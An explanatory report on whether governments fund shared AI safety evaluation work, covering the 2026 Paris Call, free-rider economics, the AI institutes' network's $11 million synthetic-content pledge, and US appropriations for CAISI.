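# Do governments pay what they pledge for shared AI safety work?

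## What a funding pledge is, and why states underpay for shared goods

On 9 November 2026, at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France, nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The declaration covers frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating these models and managing their risks, supported by shared technical standards and testing tools. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. The Élysée, the French presidency, published the text that evening as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Government of the Netherlands posted it the next morning, with a list of signatories, as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The text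 contains no sum, payer or budget. It mentions "adequate resources" once, in a passage about the companies' internal governance.

Keeping these promises costs money. Someone has to write the tests, rerun them whenever a new model comes out, pay for the computing time and look after the repository. The declaration leaves some of this to existing bodies such as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), a group of government AI institutes formed in 2024, but it assigns them no funds. A funding pledge, in the strict sense, is a public statement by a government that it will contribute a stated sum or resource, and the Paris Call does not meet that definition.

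Press counts of the signatories differ. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* both give six states and ten companies, while Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also includes Japan. The Dutch list includes the most states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Its companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Stanciuc also lists Sakana AI. BetaKit reports that the declaration remains open to new endorsements, which may explain some of the differences.

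The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting. Critics have mostly complained that nothing enforces it. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a technology law scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that it will not work without people to do the follow-up. His objection is partly about funding, because those people would need salaries.

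### What states can share and what they can withhold

A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives a stable climate and disease eradication as examples. It contrasts these with club goods, such as satellite networks, which many people can use at once but whose owners can exclude people.

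Much of what AI safety work produces is a public good. A published method for testing whether a model will help someone build a chemical weapon is as useful to the hundredth institute that runs it as to the first, and once it is online, nobody can keep it from a state that paid nothing. The same is true of technical standards and of published research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Blomquist and colleagues write that patents may hold back a new technique for a while, but that the knowledge tends to influence the whole field in the end.

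Computing time, research money and specialist staff are limited, and whoever holds them can refuse to share them. An evaluator who spends a week on one model can't spend that week on another. So a state that contributes to shared safety work gives up limited resources it could have kept for itself, while the results are often free to everyone.

Some outputs are not available to everyone, though. The company that built a model decides who may examine it before release. Darren Jones, a former British Cabinet minister, said in September 2026 that Britain has "special access" to American models through its AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI (Nation.Cymru, *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*). A joint international laboratory would not automatically get such access. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and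 colleagues, 2023) proposed an "AI Safety Project" similar to the physics laboratory CERN and listed the difficulty of securing adequate model access among the project's main weaknesses.

Governments can also keep findings to themselves. When Britain and Canada renewed their AI security partnership in October 2026, they agreed to share sensitive reporting through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* has the text. The Paris Call also allows governments to withhold findings, because its promise to publish covers only "non-sensitive" ones, and the signatories did not define the word.

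This division affects who has a reason to pay. If a state can see certain test results only by joining a group and paying its share, it has a reason to pay whenever the results are worth the fee. It has no such reason to pay for published results, which it can read for free. Some safety tools also help to build stronger systems, a problem Blomquist and colleagues call the entanglement of safety with capabilities. Governments may want to keep such tools private to hold on to a technological lead, even where sharing them would make AI safer for everyone. A government can therefore spend heavily on AI testing and contribute little that other states can use.

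### A worked example with five states

Free riding means benefiting from a public good while leaving others to pay for it. The temptation can be strong even among states that all want the work done, as a small example shows.

Five states are each asked for $10 million to fund a programme of published AI safety tests. Every $1 million paid produces work worth $0.4 million to each of the five. If all five pay, the programme has $50 million and each state gets $20 million of value, a net gain of $10 million after its own payment. If one state doesn't pay and the other four do, the programme has $40 million and the state that didn't pay has a net gain of $16 million. If nobody pays, every state's net gain is zero.

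| States that pay | Net gain of each payer | Net gain of each non-payer | Net gain of all five together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $0 | $0 |
| 1 | −$6m | $4m | $10m |
| 2 | −$2m | $8m | $20m |
| 3 | $2m | $12m | $30m |
| 4 | $6m | $16m | $40m |
| 5 | $10m | – | $50m |

A state in the table that stops paying moves up one row and one column to the right, and ends up $6 million better off. This is true however many of the other four pay, because a state that spends $10 million gets only $4 million of its own spending back. The other four lose $4 million each, so the group loses $10 million overall each time a state stops paying. If each state decides separately, five states that would all prefer the bottom row can end up in the top row, where no one pays.

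The result holds only if a dollar of contribution returns less than a dollar to the state that pays it (here 40 cents) and more than a dollar to the whole group (here two dollars). The first condition fails if one of the five states has a very large AI industry and gets $1.2 million of value from every $1 million spent. That state would pay its full $10 million even if it paid alone, and the others could benefit without contributing. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors with enough resources and enough at stake to provide a good whatever anyone else does. The formal theory of burden-sharing, which covers how states divide the cost of a shared good, grew out of this kind of asymmetry, with NATO as its classic case.

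States also have more reason to pay when the decision repeats. If the five states meet every year, and the other four stop paying for good once one defects, the defector collects $16 million once and nothing afterwards, while a state that keeps paying nets $10 million every year. If a state values a dollar next year at δ dollars today, paying every year is worth 10/(1 − δ) million dollars to it, which exceeds 16 million when δ is above 0.375. Few governments are impatient enough to fall below that threshold. But the arrangement works only if the four can see who has paid and would really end a programme they value to punish one defector. The second condition is hard to believe when the programme protects everybody.

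Not every refusal is free riding, either. The example assumes that all five states value the work equally, but real governments disagree about its value. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump, in a speech at the UN in September 2026, ruled out American support for any "globalist scheme" of AI control. A government that sees no value in joint institutions of this sort is not free riding, because it sees no benefit in what others would fund. Outsiders can find it hard to tell such a government from one that values the work and hopes others will fund it, since neither pays and the free rider has good reason to claim that it sees no value in the work.

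### From statement to payment

Between a statement and a payment there are usually several steps, and a government can stop after any of them.

The earliest is a declaration without a sum, such as the Paris Call or the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which 20 countries issued at the UN in September 2026. The signatories of the second want UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards and enable verification. Such an institution would need staff and an annual budget, but exploring the idea doesn't commit any state to provide them.

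The next kind of commitment is an announced sum. The day after that statement, reporters asked Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, whether his country was taking a leading role internationally. According to Karadeglija, he said in part that Canada is investing $150 million in the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's work on building a safer AI. This is more of a pledge than the declaration because it has an amount and a recipient, which a later reader can check. But an amount given at a press conference often comes without a schedule, and without one nobody can say when the money is late.

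A signed agreement adds terms to a pledge. The UNDP Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office administers United Nations funds that pool money from several governments. Its glossary, *UN pooled funding key concepts and terms*, defines a "commitment" as an amount that a contributor has put into a signed arrangement with the office. A commitment may be paid or still pending, so a signature does not prove payment.

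In most democracies the executive signs funding pledges and the legislature controls the money. A government cannot pay most of its pledges without an appropriation, which is a legislature's decision to release money for a purpose. The legislature may make that decision before or after the executive signs. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that keeps the main statistics on foreign aid, includes this step when it defines a commitment as a firm written obligation "backed by the appropriation or availability of the necessary funds".

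So "committed" covers different stages. A sum that the UN office records as committed may still be waiting for a parliamentary vote, and the OECD would not count it until the funds were available. School of Data's *Things to understand before diving into the data*, a guide for people who work with aid figures, uses a looser definition than either, under which a "formal declaration" of what a donor will pay is enough. Anyone comparing committed sums from two sources needs to know which definition each one uses.

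Disbursement is the transfer of money to the recipient. School of Data dates it to when the money leaves the donor. For most purposes, the donor has then kept its pledge, though the work may not begin for some time. The UN office separately defines "allocation" as the amount a fund's steering committee approves for a particular project. Money can sit in the fund's account until the committee approves its use.

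### The delivery ratio

The delivery ratio is the amount a government has paid by a given date divided by the amount it pledged to pay by then. If a government promises $50 million in five equal yearly payments and has paid $15 million after two years, its delivery ratio is 0.75, because it owed $20 million by that point. Dividing by the full $50 million gives 0.3, which makes the government look far worse than it is because it counts payments that are not yet due. Leaving out the date has the opposite effect, since a government that is years behind can still describe its pledge as under way. The ratio cannot be calculated for the Paris Call, which set no amount to be paid by a given date.

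Even a correct delivery ratio can mislead, partly because it counts relabelled old money as well as new money. New money is funding that a government would not have spent on the purpose without the pledge. In February 2025 the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced that the EU would mobilise €200 billion for AI investment. According to NBC Los Angeles' *U.S. and Britain snub international AI accord in Paris*, investors and industry had already announced €150 billion of this, and the other €50 billion was added. The money was for building AI rather than making it safe, but the same calculation applies to safety pledges. If the full €200 billion arrives, the delivery ratio will be 1.0, even though the announcement will have added at most a quarter of the money.

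In-kind contributions cause a different problem, because someone has to put a price on the staff, computing time, equipment or testing work that a state gives instead of cash. On the day of the Paris Call, the UK Government issued its own account of the meeting, *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), which mentions the expertise that Britain could offer through AISI but does not mention money. A few weeks later Prime Minister Andy Burnham went further, saying in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* that he was opening up the institute's capabilities and expertise to other countries. This offer has no stated value, though it may well be worth more than cash, since few countries have people who can do this work. If a state pledges $10 million and sends 20 evaluators for a year, the same work would count as half the pledge at a salary cost of $250,000 each, or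 all of it at a consultancy rate of $500,000 each.

Some pledges are too small to require any change. Suppose one of the five states was already going to spend $1 million on published tests. It pledges $1 million, pays on time and scores 1.0. Its neighbour pledges the full $10 million, runs into a budget crisis and pays $6 million, so it scores only 0.6 despite giving six times as much. A government can protect its score by promising little, so a high delivery ratio across a group of states may mean that they are reliable or only that they are cautious. Telling which requires knowing what each state would have spent without the pledge. Nobody can observe that directly, so the usual substitute is the state's budget from earlier years.

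### Cheap talk and costly commitments

Cheap talk is a game theory term for a statement that a speaker can make or go back on without penalty. Scholars of diplomacy use it to explain why governments often disbelieve one another. *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2024) argues that in highly adversarial situations, threats with no direct downside for the state making them sometimes cannot change what the other side believes, because a bluffing state would say the same thing.

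When states want the same outcome and only need to agree on how to reach it, announcing their plans is often sufficient. The standard format for test results in the Paris Call is close to such a case, because a government that wants comparable results gains little by announcing one format and using another. Paying for the tests is different because, as in the example with five states, each government does better by promising to contribute and then holding back.

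Requiring part of a pledge upfront can separate governments that intend to pay from those that don't. For example, a government might gain $1 million worth of goodwill by announcing a $10 million pledge. If the announcement is free, every government will make one, including those that don't intend to pay, so observers learn nothing from it. If governments must pay $2 million in cash when they announce, one that wants only the goodwill would lose $1 million, so it won't pledge. A government that intends to pay loses almost nothing, because the $2 million is its first instalment.

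In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways of attaching such a cost. Leaders can "sink costs" by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops. They can also "tie hands" by ensuring that they will suffer later if they fail to follow through, typically because voters at home punish them for backing down. Fearon was writing about war and crisis bargaining, but the logic extends to promises. A paper by Branislav Slantchev defines tied-hands costs as those that actors incur only if they fail to carry out "some threat or promise".

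A state sinks costs when it pays cash into a joint fund before other states have acted, or builds a testing laboratory for the shared programme. It ties its hands when it signs an agreement that turns missed payments into a legal debt, or that suspends its vote while its payments are overdue. Assessed contributions, which members of an organisation legally owe under an agreed formula, tie a state's hands. Voluntary contributions, which a state chooses to give and may stop giving, do not, unless it would lose something by stopping. Both of Fearon's kinds of commitment are costly commitments, the opposite of cheap talk.

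Tying hands and sinking costs affect the five states differently. Paying is the better choice for a state only if breaking the pledge costs it more than the $6 million it gains by defecting. A penalty of $7 million is enough, and it costs the state nothing if the state pays. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying hands for a similar reason. Sinking costs gives a state less reason to pay what it still owes. A state that has already put in $3 million owes another $7 million, which will return $2.8 million to it, so it is still tempted to stop. The first $3 million shows that the state cared enough to start. It also funds the shared work, whereas a military mobilisation that ends in peace leaves little behind.

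Many pledges fit neither description well. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two more types. Instalment costs fall due in the future whatever happens, like the upkeep of a foreign military base after it is built. Reducible costs are ones a state pays at once and can recover by following through, like a refundable deposit. A promise to run a testing laboratory for ten years mostly involves instalment costs. Quek points out that a state may stop paying these halfway unless it is irrevocably bound to continue, so the promise needs some device for tying hands to support it. A legislature that votes money one year at a time leaves it uncertain whether the state will keep paying.

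Quek also ran controlled experiments on how believable people find each type. Compared with a costless signal, sunk, tied-hands and instalment costs raised credibility only when they were high, while reducible costs raised it even when they were low. Because the experiments measured perception, they are evidence about whether other governments will trust a pledge, but not about whether the state will pay it. They suggest that a token first payment would do little to win trust.

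CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied the same four types to AI in 2023. It listed large investments in testing facilities under sunk costs, and public commitments to test AI models under tying hands. The Paris Call ties its signatories' hands a little by that classification, because a government that refused to publish any results would be visibly breaking its word. It does not tie their hands on funding, because an audience can punish a broken promise only if it can tell that the promise was broken, which requires an amount and a date. Even if a pledge included both, voters would be unlikely to follow the payment record of an international testing fund closely, and the leader who made a ten-year pledge has often left office by the time it falls short.

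Governments may also not want to be bound. The idea that a state gains credibility by tying its own hands goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling in the 1950s. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, challenges it by arguing that states usually avoid doing so. Reiter writes about American security commitments, but finance ministries have a similar motive. They cannot move money they owe by treaty when a recession or a war comes, while a declaration with no figure in it leaves them free to decide every year.

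## The AI institutes' network and its $11 million research pledge

None of the Network's published documents obliges its members to pay for anything. The group grew out of the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science, which ten countries and the European Union issued at a summit in South Korea on 21 May 2024. The statement set no specific goals or working methods, as the Washington think tank CSIS noted in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). It listed activities that cooperation "may include", such as coordinating research, sharing resources and developing tests of AI models together.

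The United States announced the network's first members in September 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed at Seoul but take part only through the EU. Kenya became a member although it had not signed.

The members first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, with the United States as chair. Under their mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024), members plan to advance research on the risks of advanced AI, build common practices for testing it, agree on how to interpret the tests, and help countries at all levels of development take part. The statement does not mention money, and it qualifies even the sharing of test results with the words "as appropriate".

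### No budget, no secretariat, no dues

Just before the meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) wrote in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that the Network had no secretariat and had not needed dedicated funding. The British and American institutes organised the meetings and circulated information, with help from the US State and Commerce Departments, so national governments paid for this work directly. The Network also had no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions. Adan and colleagues saw it more as a gathering of separate bodies than as a single organisation.

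That arrangement soon came under strain. According to slides from Korea AISI, the South Korean institute, it was undecided who would chair the Network from the Paris AI summit of February 2025 until July. In October the institute's head, Kim Myung-joo, said that Britain was about to take over the leadership and that cooperation remained strong despite changes in US policy (Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*). Members confirmed the change in San Diego in December 2025. They also dropped "safety" from the name, changing it from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

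The British government's press release on the change, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), names Britain as Network Coordinator but mentions no budget or dues. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), which describes the Network's meeting in Seoul in July 2026, doesn't mention them either. Members may have occasionally split the cost of an event, but if they paid regular dues, these documents would probably say so.

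States owe the Network no payments, so they cannot fall behind. The only money governments have announced under the Network's name is a research pledge from November 2024.

### What the $11 million consisted of

On the first day in San Francisco, the US government announced "more than $11 million" for research on synthetic content, meaning AI-generated text, images, audio and video. The worry was fraud, impersonation and sexual imagery of children or of people who had not consented. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the details in *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* (2024), a fact sheet on the launch.

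| Funder | Sum | Period | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, through USAID | $3.8m | US fiscal year 2025 | Safe and responsible AI in USAID's partner countries, "including" research on synthetic content |
| Australia, through CSIRO | A$2.2m ($1.42m) a year | No end date | Identifying and reducing the risks of synthetic content |
| South Korea, through its AI safety institute | $1.8m a year, $7.2m in all | Four years | Detecting, preventing and reducing the risks of synthetic content |
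| Knight Foundation | $3m | Not given | Scholarship in line with the Network's research agenda |
| AI Safety Fund | $1m | Not given | Safeguards in the design, use and evaluation of AI models |
| Omidyar Network | $250,000 | 2025 | Support for the research agenda |

Adding the first year of the Australian and Korean money to the other four sums gives $11.27 million, which is consistent with the $11 million headline figure. Including all four years of the Korean money would raise the total to $16.67 million. Governments account for $7.02 million, or 62%, of the $11.27 million, and the rest comes from two foundations and a fund that AI companies and philanthropists set up together.

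Only three of the Network's ten members contributed anything. Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya and Singapore are not on the list. The funders did not pool their money. Each chose its own projects, so the $11 million was the total of separate plans on the same subject.

The American share was also less clearly committed to research on synthetic content than the headline implied. USAID, the US foreign aid agency, assigned its $3.8 million to a broad programme of AI work abroad that included synthetic content, and the fact sheet does not give the amount for that part. The agency could have spent the whole sum as described and put very little into the research.

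NIST does not say whether any of the six funders pledged new money, and there are reasons to doubt that three of them did. The AI Safety Fund had existed since late 2023 with more than $10 million, so its $1 million probably came from money it already held. The fact sheet's wording is that CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, "is investing" its money, which reads like a description of a current programme. In South Korea, Kim said in November 2024 that the country had already allocated a budget for deepfake countermeasures for the following year, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. If the pledge is part of that budget, Korea was telling its partners about an existing plan rather than responding to them.

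### What became of each share

USAID's share was the largest on the first-year count and the most likely to have failed. On 10 March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government was cancelling 83% of the agency's programmes. Bloomberg Law's *AI Early Warning for Disease, Famine at Risk in USAID Tear-Down* (2025) reported that the cancelled contracts included an AI system that detected tuberculosis from the sound of coughs and another that warned of famine. A programme with the Mozilla Foundation to teach responsible computing in Kenya, South Africa and other countries also lost its support, which put $1.8 million of federal money at risk. The $3.8 million was meant for very similar work. The agency officially closed on 1 July 2025, according to Aspen Digital's *Reimagining AI in the Wake of USAID* (2025), three months before the end of the pledge's fiscal year.

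It is unclear what happened to the $3.8 million. Rubio said that about 1,000 surviving programmes would move to the State Department, and a spokesperson did not tell Bloomberg Law whether any of them involved AI. The public lists of cancelled contracts were incomplete at the time. Rubio spoke of 5,200 cancellations, but the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting office under Elon Musk, had posted about 2,900. A web search found no mention of the $3.8 million after the announcement. Federal award databases, which the search did not cover, might still show that USAID spent part of it before the agency closed.

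Of the six funders, only the AI Safety Fund is known to have invited applications soon after the pledge, and it did so within four weeks. Its call, *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation* (2024), offered grants of up to $500,000 for projects of up to a year. Most of the call concerned AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, but its last topic was the authentication of synthetic media. There the fund sought ways to test whether watermarks and similar markers withstand attempts to remove or forge them, which is also a priority in the Network's research agenda.

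In 2025 the AI Safety Fund gave more than $5 million to 11 projects on subjects such as biological threats, cyberattacks and the monitoring of AI agents. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the projects by title, and no title mentions synthetic content, though a project could cover it without naming it in the title. The Forum, an industry body, took over the fund from its original manager, the Meridian Institute, which announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks in AI safety and security.

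South Korea has plenty of related work. The Asia Business Daily reported in October 2025 that deepfake detection was a key project at the country's AI safety institute. In April 2025, Korea and Singapore also opened a joint grant call for a deepfake detector suited to Asian languages. According to AI Singapore's *AI FOR DEEPFAKE DETECTION*, the Korean side would pay its researchers up to 1.6 billion won, roughly $1.1 million, over three years. A team from Singapore Management University and Sungkyunkwan University won the grant and planned to start in January 2026 (Loh, *SMU and South Korea to create seminal AI deepfake detection tool*, 2025).

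The call does not mention the Network, and the money came from a different Korean agency. Even if all of it counted towards the pledge, it would cover only about a fifth of the $1.8 million a year that Korea promised. The rest may be part of the institute's ordinary budget. Three web searches, two of them in Korean, found no record that tracks the $7.2 million.

Australia's record is similar. In March 2025, CSIRO's *Research reveals major vulnerabilities in deepfake detectors* (2025) described a study with Sungkyunkwan University of 16 leading detectors, none of which could reliably identify real-world deepfakes. The agency therefore works on the subject, but the study came out only four months after the pledge, so it probably began before the pledge. Web searches found no trace of the A$2.2 million a year or of a Knight Foundation grant matching the $3 million. What happened to the Omidyar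 Network's $250,000 has not been checked.

The public record does not confirm payment under any of the five lines checked. That does not mean the funders defaulted, because a science agency that funds its own laboratory has no reason to publish proof of payment. If USAID paid nothing and everyone else paid in full, the delivery ratio for the first year would be 0.66. The actual ratio could be much lower, but nobody outside the funders knows. A secretariat might have asked each funder for a yearly report, but nobody at the Network had that job.

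Canada, which had pledged nothing, later funded some of the same research. In October 2025 the research organisation CIFAR, which runs part of the Canadian AI Safety Institute's programme, invited proposals from social scientists and humanities scholars. CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025) linked to the Network's agenda and listed synthetic content as one of its four areas of interest. It offered up to six projects as much as C$70,000 each per year for two years, a maximum of C$840,000 in total. The sum is small, but applicants could see the amount, the deadline and the date by which work had to start.

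### The joint tests and the shared papers

Members have also contributed staff time and software, and these contributions are much better documented. Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint test before the San Francisco meeting. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for general academic knowledge, performance across languages, and a tendency to invent things when it should answer only from a supplied text. They wanted to find out how well institutes could test together. NIST reported that small differences in method, and in how testers optimised the model, could affect the results. Two institutes can therefore disagree about a model because they set up the same test differently, and neither would discover this by working alone.

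Members described this as a pilot for a broader exercise before the Paris summit, and by July 2025 they had reached their third exercise, on AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Britain led the part on cybersecurity, and the two published the findings together. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources names four Australian organisations that did technical work for the third exercise: CSIRO's data science arm, the Gradient Institute, Mileva Security Labs and an institute at the University of New South Wales. Singapore had also built Moonshot, and Britain had built Inspect, the toolkits that the Korean institute's slides list for the joint tests.

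Australia and Canada led the writing of the research agenda that the $11 million was supposed to support. Members had a first version in November 2024. The final version, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Research agenda on risks from synthetic content* (2025), is dated 14 July 2025. It covers how to improve the safeguards inside AI models, how to evaluate techniques that show where content came from, how synthetic content affects public trust, and which new methods are worth developing. One problem it describes is that watermarks in AI-generated text do not survive translation into another language. Another is that detection tools are more likely to flag essays by people writing English as a second language.

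The final text, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Research Agenda on Risks from Synthetic Content*, does not bind members. Its nine listed supporters do not include the United States, which had announced the pledge and was to provide the largest single share of it in the first year. American representatives still attended the Network's meeting in Vancouver that month, where Kenya was the only absent member.

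After San Diego the work moved towards guidance for evaluators. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (2026) lists eight points members agreed on, including that evaluators should state their objectives before they start and report their methods so that others can repeat the test. It also lists five open questions, and by July 2026 three members had each published a paper on one of them. Singapore wrote about testing whole AI systems rather than models alone, Canada about which information evaluators should share, and France about what to prioritise when money, time and access are short. In February Britain promised to turn the discussions into more detailed guidance later in the year, and members had completed the first guide by the July meeting.

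### Has shared labour been more reliable than shared cash?

On this evidence, the network has kept its promises of joint work. Its members said they would hold further joint tests, finish a research agenda and write common guidance, and they did all three within about 20 months. There is less evidence that the pledged money was paid. The record shows one funding call with no matching award, one agency that no longer exists, and several sums that don't appear again after they were pledged.

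This is partly because labour needs no new decision from a legislature. An institute that already employs evaluators can lend them to a joint test for a few weeks under its existing budget. It also benefits from the test itself, because it has to test AI agents anyway and learns from seeing how others do it. In the five-state example, a state held back because each dollar it contributed returned only 40 cents to it. An institute that would otherwise have to work out the same methods alone may well gain more than the staff time it contributes is worth.

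The comparison makes contributions of labour look somewhat better than they should, though, because no member promised a number of staff or hours, so none could fall short. A government that sent one person to a few video calls would have met its commitment as fully as Singapore, which led half of an exercise. Members have also shared the work unevenly. Britain has helped to lead tests, now coordinates the group, and has an institute with several times the budget of most others. This is close to what Olson called a privileged group, in which one member gains enough from a good to provide it whatever the rest do. If Britain lost interest, the others might not take over its work.

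Joint work also depends on political permission. In October 2026, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* in The Straits Times carried a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to give Britain's institute new models before release, then reversed the request. Such a request can stop the most valuable part of the British evaluators' work without changing any budget, because they cost the same whether or not they have a model to test.

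### Should core members pay?

Adan and colleagues proposed giving the Network a firmer structure. Countries with established institutes would be core members, with full votes, the right to lead working groups and access to all shared resources. In return they would contribute to running the Network, for instance by hosting meetings. Countries just starting work on AI safety would join as associates without a vote, and companies, universities and others could observe. A small secretariat would have permanent places for the most developed institutes, probably the British and American ones, and one to three places that rotated among the other core members.

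Joint funding would pay for the secretariat and the working groups, and would help members that could not otherwise afford to take part. Contributions could be voluntary at first. Adan and colleagues suggested that if the Network became a proper institution, a formula could set what each member owed, based on factors such as GDP. CSIS recommended that members who invest more time, money and expertise get a greater say. Under that rule, a state that contributed more would gain influence, which it could not get just by reading the free published results.

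Both papers also describe drawbacks. With formal tiers, members have to decide who belongs in each, and a government that expected a vote may resent being an observer. China is the hardest case, because it is important to AI development and some members do not want to share sensitive work with it. CSIS warned that a larger membership could make the group less agile, and that newcomers without expertise would make cooperation more burdensome for everyone. Even a small group competes with the UN, the G7 and the OECD for the few officials who know the subject.

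Another difficulty is that the benefit most worth paying dues for is early access to unreleased models, which Adan and colleagues advised against trying to provide through the Network. Companies might share less if they knew that ten governments would see the results, some members have weaker cybersecurity than others, and the Network has no way to pressure a developer. Access would stay with the countries that had negotiated it for themselves. Paying members would get a vote, a role in the working groups and some shared tools, but states that paid nothing would still get the guidance.

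A GDP formula would also make the budget depend heavily on the United States, which produces nearly half of the members' combined GDP. If a secretariat cost $5 million a year, the American share would be more than $2 million. The other members could hardly count on that money after the closure of USAID and Trump's speech against "globalist" AI control. They could cap the American share, but then they would have to pay more themselves for services that Britain currently provides for free.

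By July 2026 the Network still had the same ten members, and the accounts of its meetings don't mention tiers or contributions. Some members have instead deepened their cooperation in pairs. Britain and Canada, for example, renewed their partnership in October 2026 and plan to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations under it, according to the UK Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

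## What governments budget for their own AI testing institutes

Because the Network has no budget, governments pay for almost all of its work through their national institutes. Each institute answers to one government, but other states use much of what it produces. Anyone can download Inspect, the British testing toolkit, without paying for its upkeep. When AISI finds a weakness in an American model and the developer fixes it, the model becomes safer for users everywhere. According to Transformer's mid-2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found.

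Spending on a national institute contributes to shared work, but other countries benefit only from what the government releases. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Transformer reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of AI models, though CAISI continued to test them. Other countries therefore got less from CAISI, although it cost American taxpayers as much as before.

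### What Congress gives CAISI

CAISI, which is part of NIST, received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The US fiscal year 2026 runs from October 2025 through September 2026.

Congress set a maximum for CAISI's 2026 funding but no minimum. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the statement that Congress issued with the spending law, which requires NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, of which "up to" $10 million is for CAISI. NIST could therefore give the centre $7 million and still comply. The money also came late, since President Trump signed the law on 23 January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year it covered.

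CAISI has more to spend in 2026 than Congress gave it because it is also borrowing. Transformer puts CAISI's funds for the year at about $15 million, including half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies replace old computer systems. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026) explains that since May 2025 the fund's managers have given priority to projects that will repay in full, although they may accept less for urgent cybersecurity work. None of these accounts gives CAISI's repayment terms. If CAISI has to repay everything, the loan lets it spend earlier but doesn't increase its total funding.

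If an evaluator costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, $10 million would employ 40 for a year and leave nothing for computing time. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the government struggles to recruit such experts because they can easily earn more in private companies. He wants CAISI to bring in talented people for limited "tours of duty" and said it "can certainly benefit from more resources".

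### Authorisation and appropriation

In the United States, Congress usually passes two kinds of law for a programme. An authorisation sets up the programme, defines its duties and often names a sum that Congress may spend on it. An appropriation releases the money. The agency can spend only what Congress has appropriated, which can be far less than the authorised sum, or nothing. An authorisation is therefore closer to a pledge than to a payment, even though it is a law.

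Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, on 18 June 2026 to give CAISI a permanent basis in law. The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That is twice the current annual appropriation and totals $120 million over six years. But Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. If it passed the bill but kept appropriating $10 million a year, CAISI would have a firmer legal basis but the same budget.

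The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0 a week after its introduction. Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, told the committee that $20 million was "insufficient" and offered an amendment raising the figure to $100 million a year. He withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know how much CAISI needed and that the amount would be clearer by the time the bill reached the House floor. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on the number of technical experts CAISI could hire. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, also supported a higher budget but did not want the amount to endanger the bill's progress.

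Transformer attributes the lower figure to House rules, which prevent a bill like this one from exceeding a funding ceiling, in this case $20 million. The two explanations are compatible. Few people on the committee seem to have thought $20 million was enough. Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat, said she would have voted for the $100 million. One of her withdrawn amendments covered the "reimbursement of loans", possibly meaning CAISI's debt.

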